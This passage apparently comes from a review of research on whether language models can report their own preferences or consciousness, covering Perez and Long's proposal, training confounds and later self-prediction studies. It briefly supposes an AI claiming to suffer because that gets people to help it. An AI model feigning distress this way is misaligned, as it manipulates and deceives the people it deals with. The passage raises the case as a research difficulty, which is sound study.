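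Training of this kind could create the state that researchers want to detect, so a model might adopt a preference rather than discover one it already had. Suppose a company rewards a companion chatbot for being truthful and, because users like it, for saying that it has preferences. The chatbot can meet both demands only by having preferences. Perez and Long point out that the answers can still be informative. If training could only have added preferences, a model that denies having any after the training probably had none before. If the company had instead rewarded denials, a report of a preference after the training would be evidence that the model had it before.

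They discuss other difficulties. An AI might claim to suffer because that gets people to help it. Its personas might give different answers, each true of the persona that gives it. Reports of consciousness won't persuade someone who believes only living organisms can be conscious. Researchers should also discount the reports if trivial changes of wording reverse them, or if two models that differ only in the order of their training examples give conflicting reports. But unreliable reports don't prove that there is nothing to report, since a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" can probably feel pain.

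Researchers have since tried parts of this programme, mostly for other reasons. Examples are the self-prediction training in section 7 and the self-ratings that Vaugrante and colleagues collected from harmful models. The proposal also needs skill on checkable questions to carry over to different ones. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, practice at reporting planted weights seemed to carry over to weights the models already had. But practice on single answers did little to help Blandfort and Pawar's models predict their own tendencies, and going from single answers to tendencies is a much smaller step than going from "uncertainty" to "desire".

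Desires are easier to check than pain, because a system that wants something should choose it when it can and give up other things to get it. Researchers could train a model on Perez and Long's questions, ask what it wants, and then offer it choices in which getting that thing means giving up something else.
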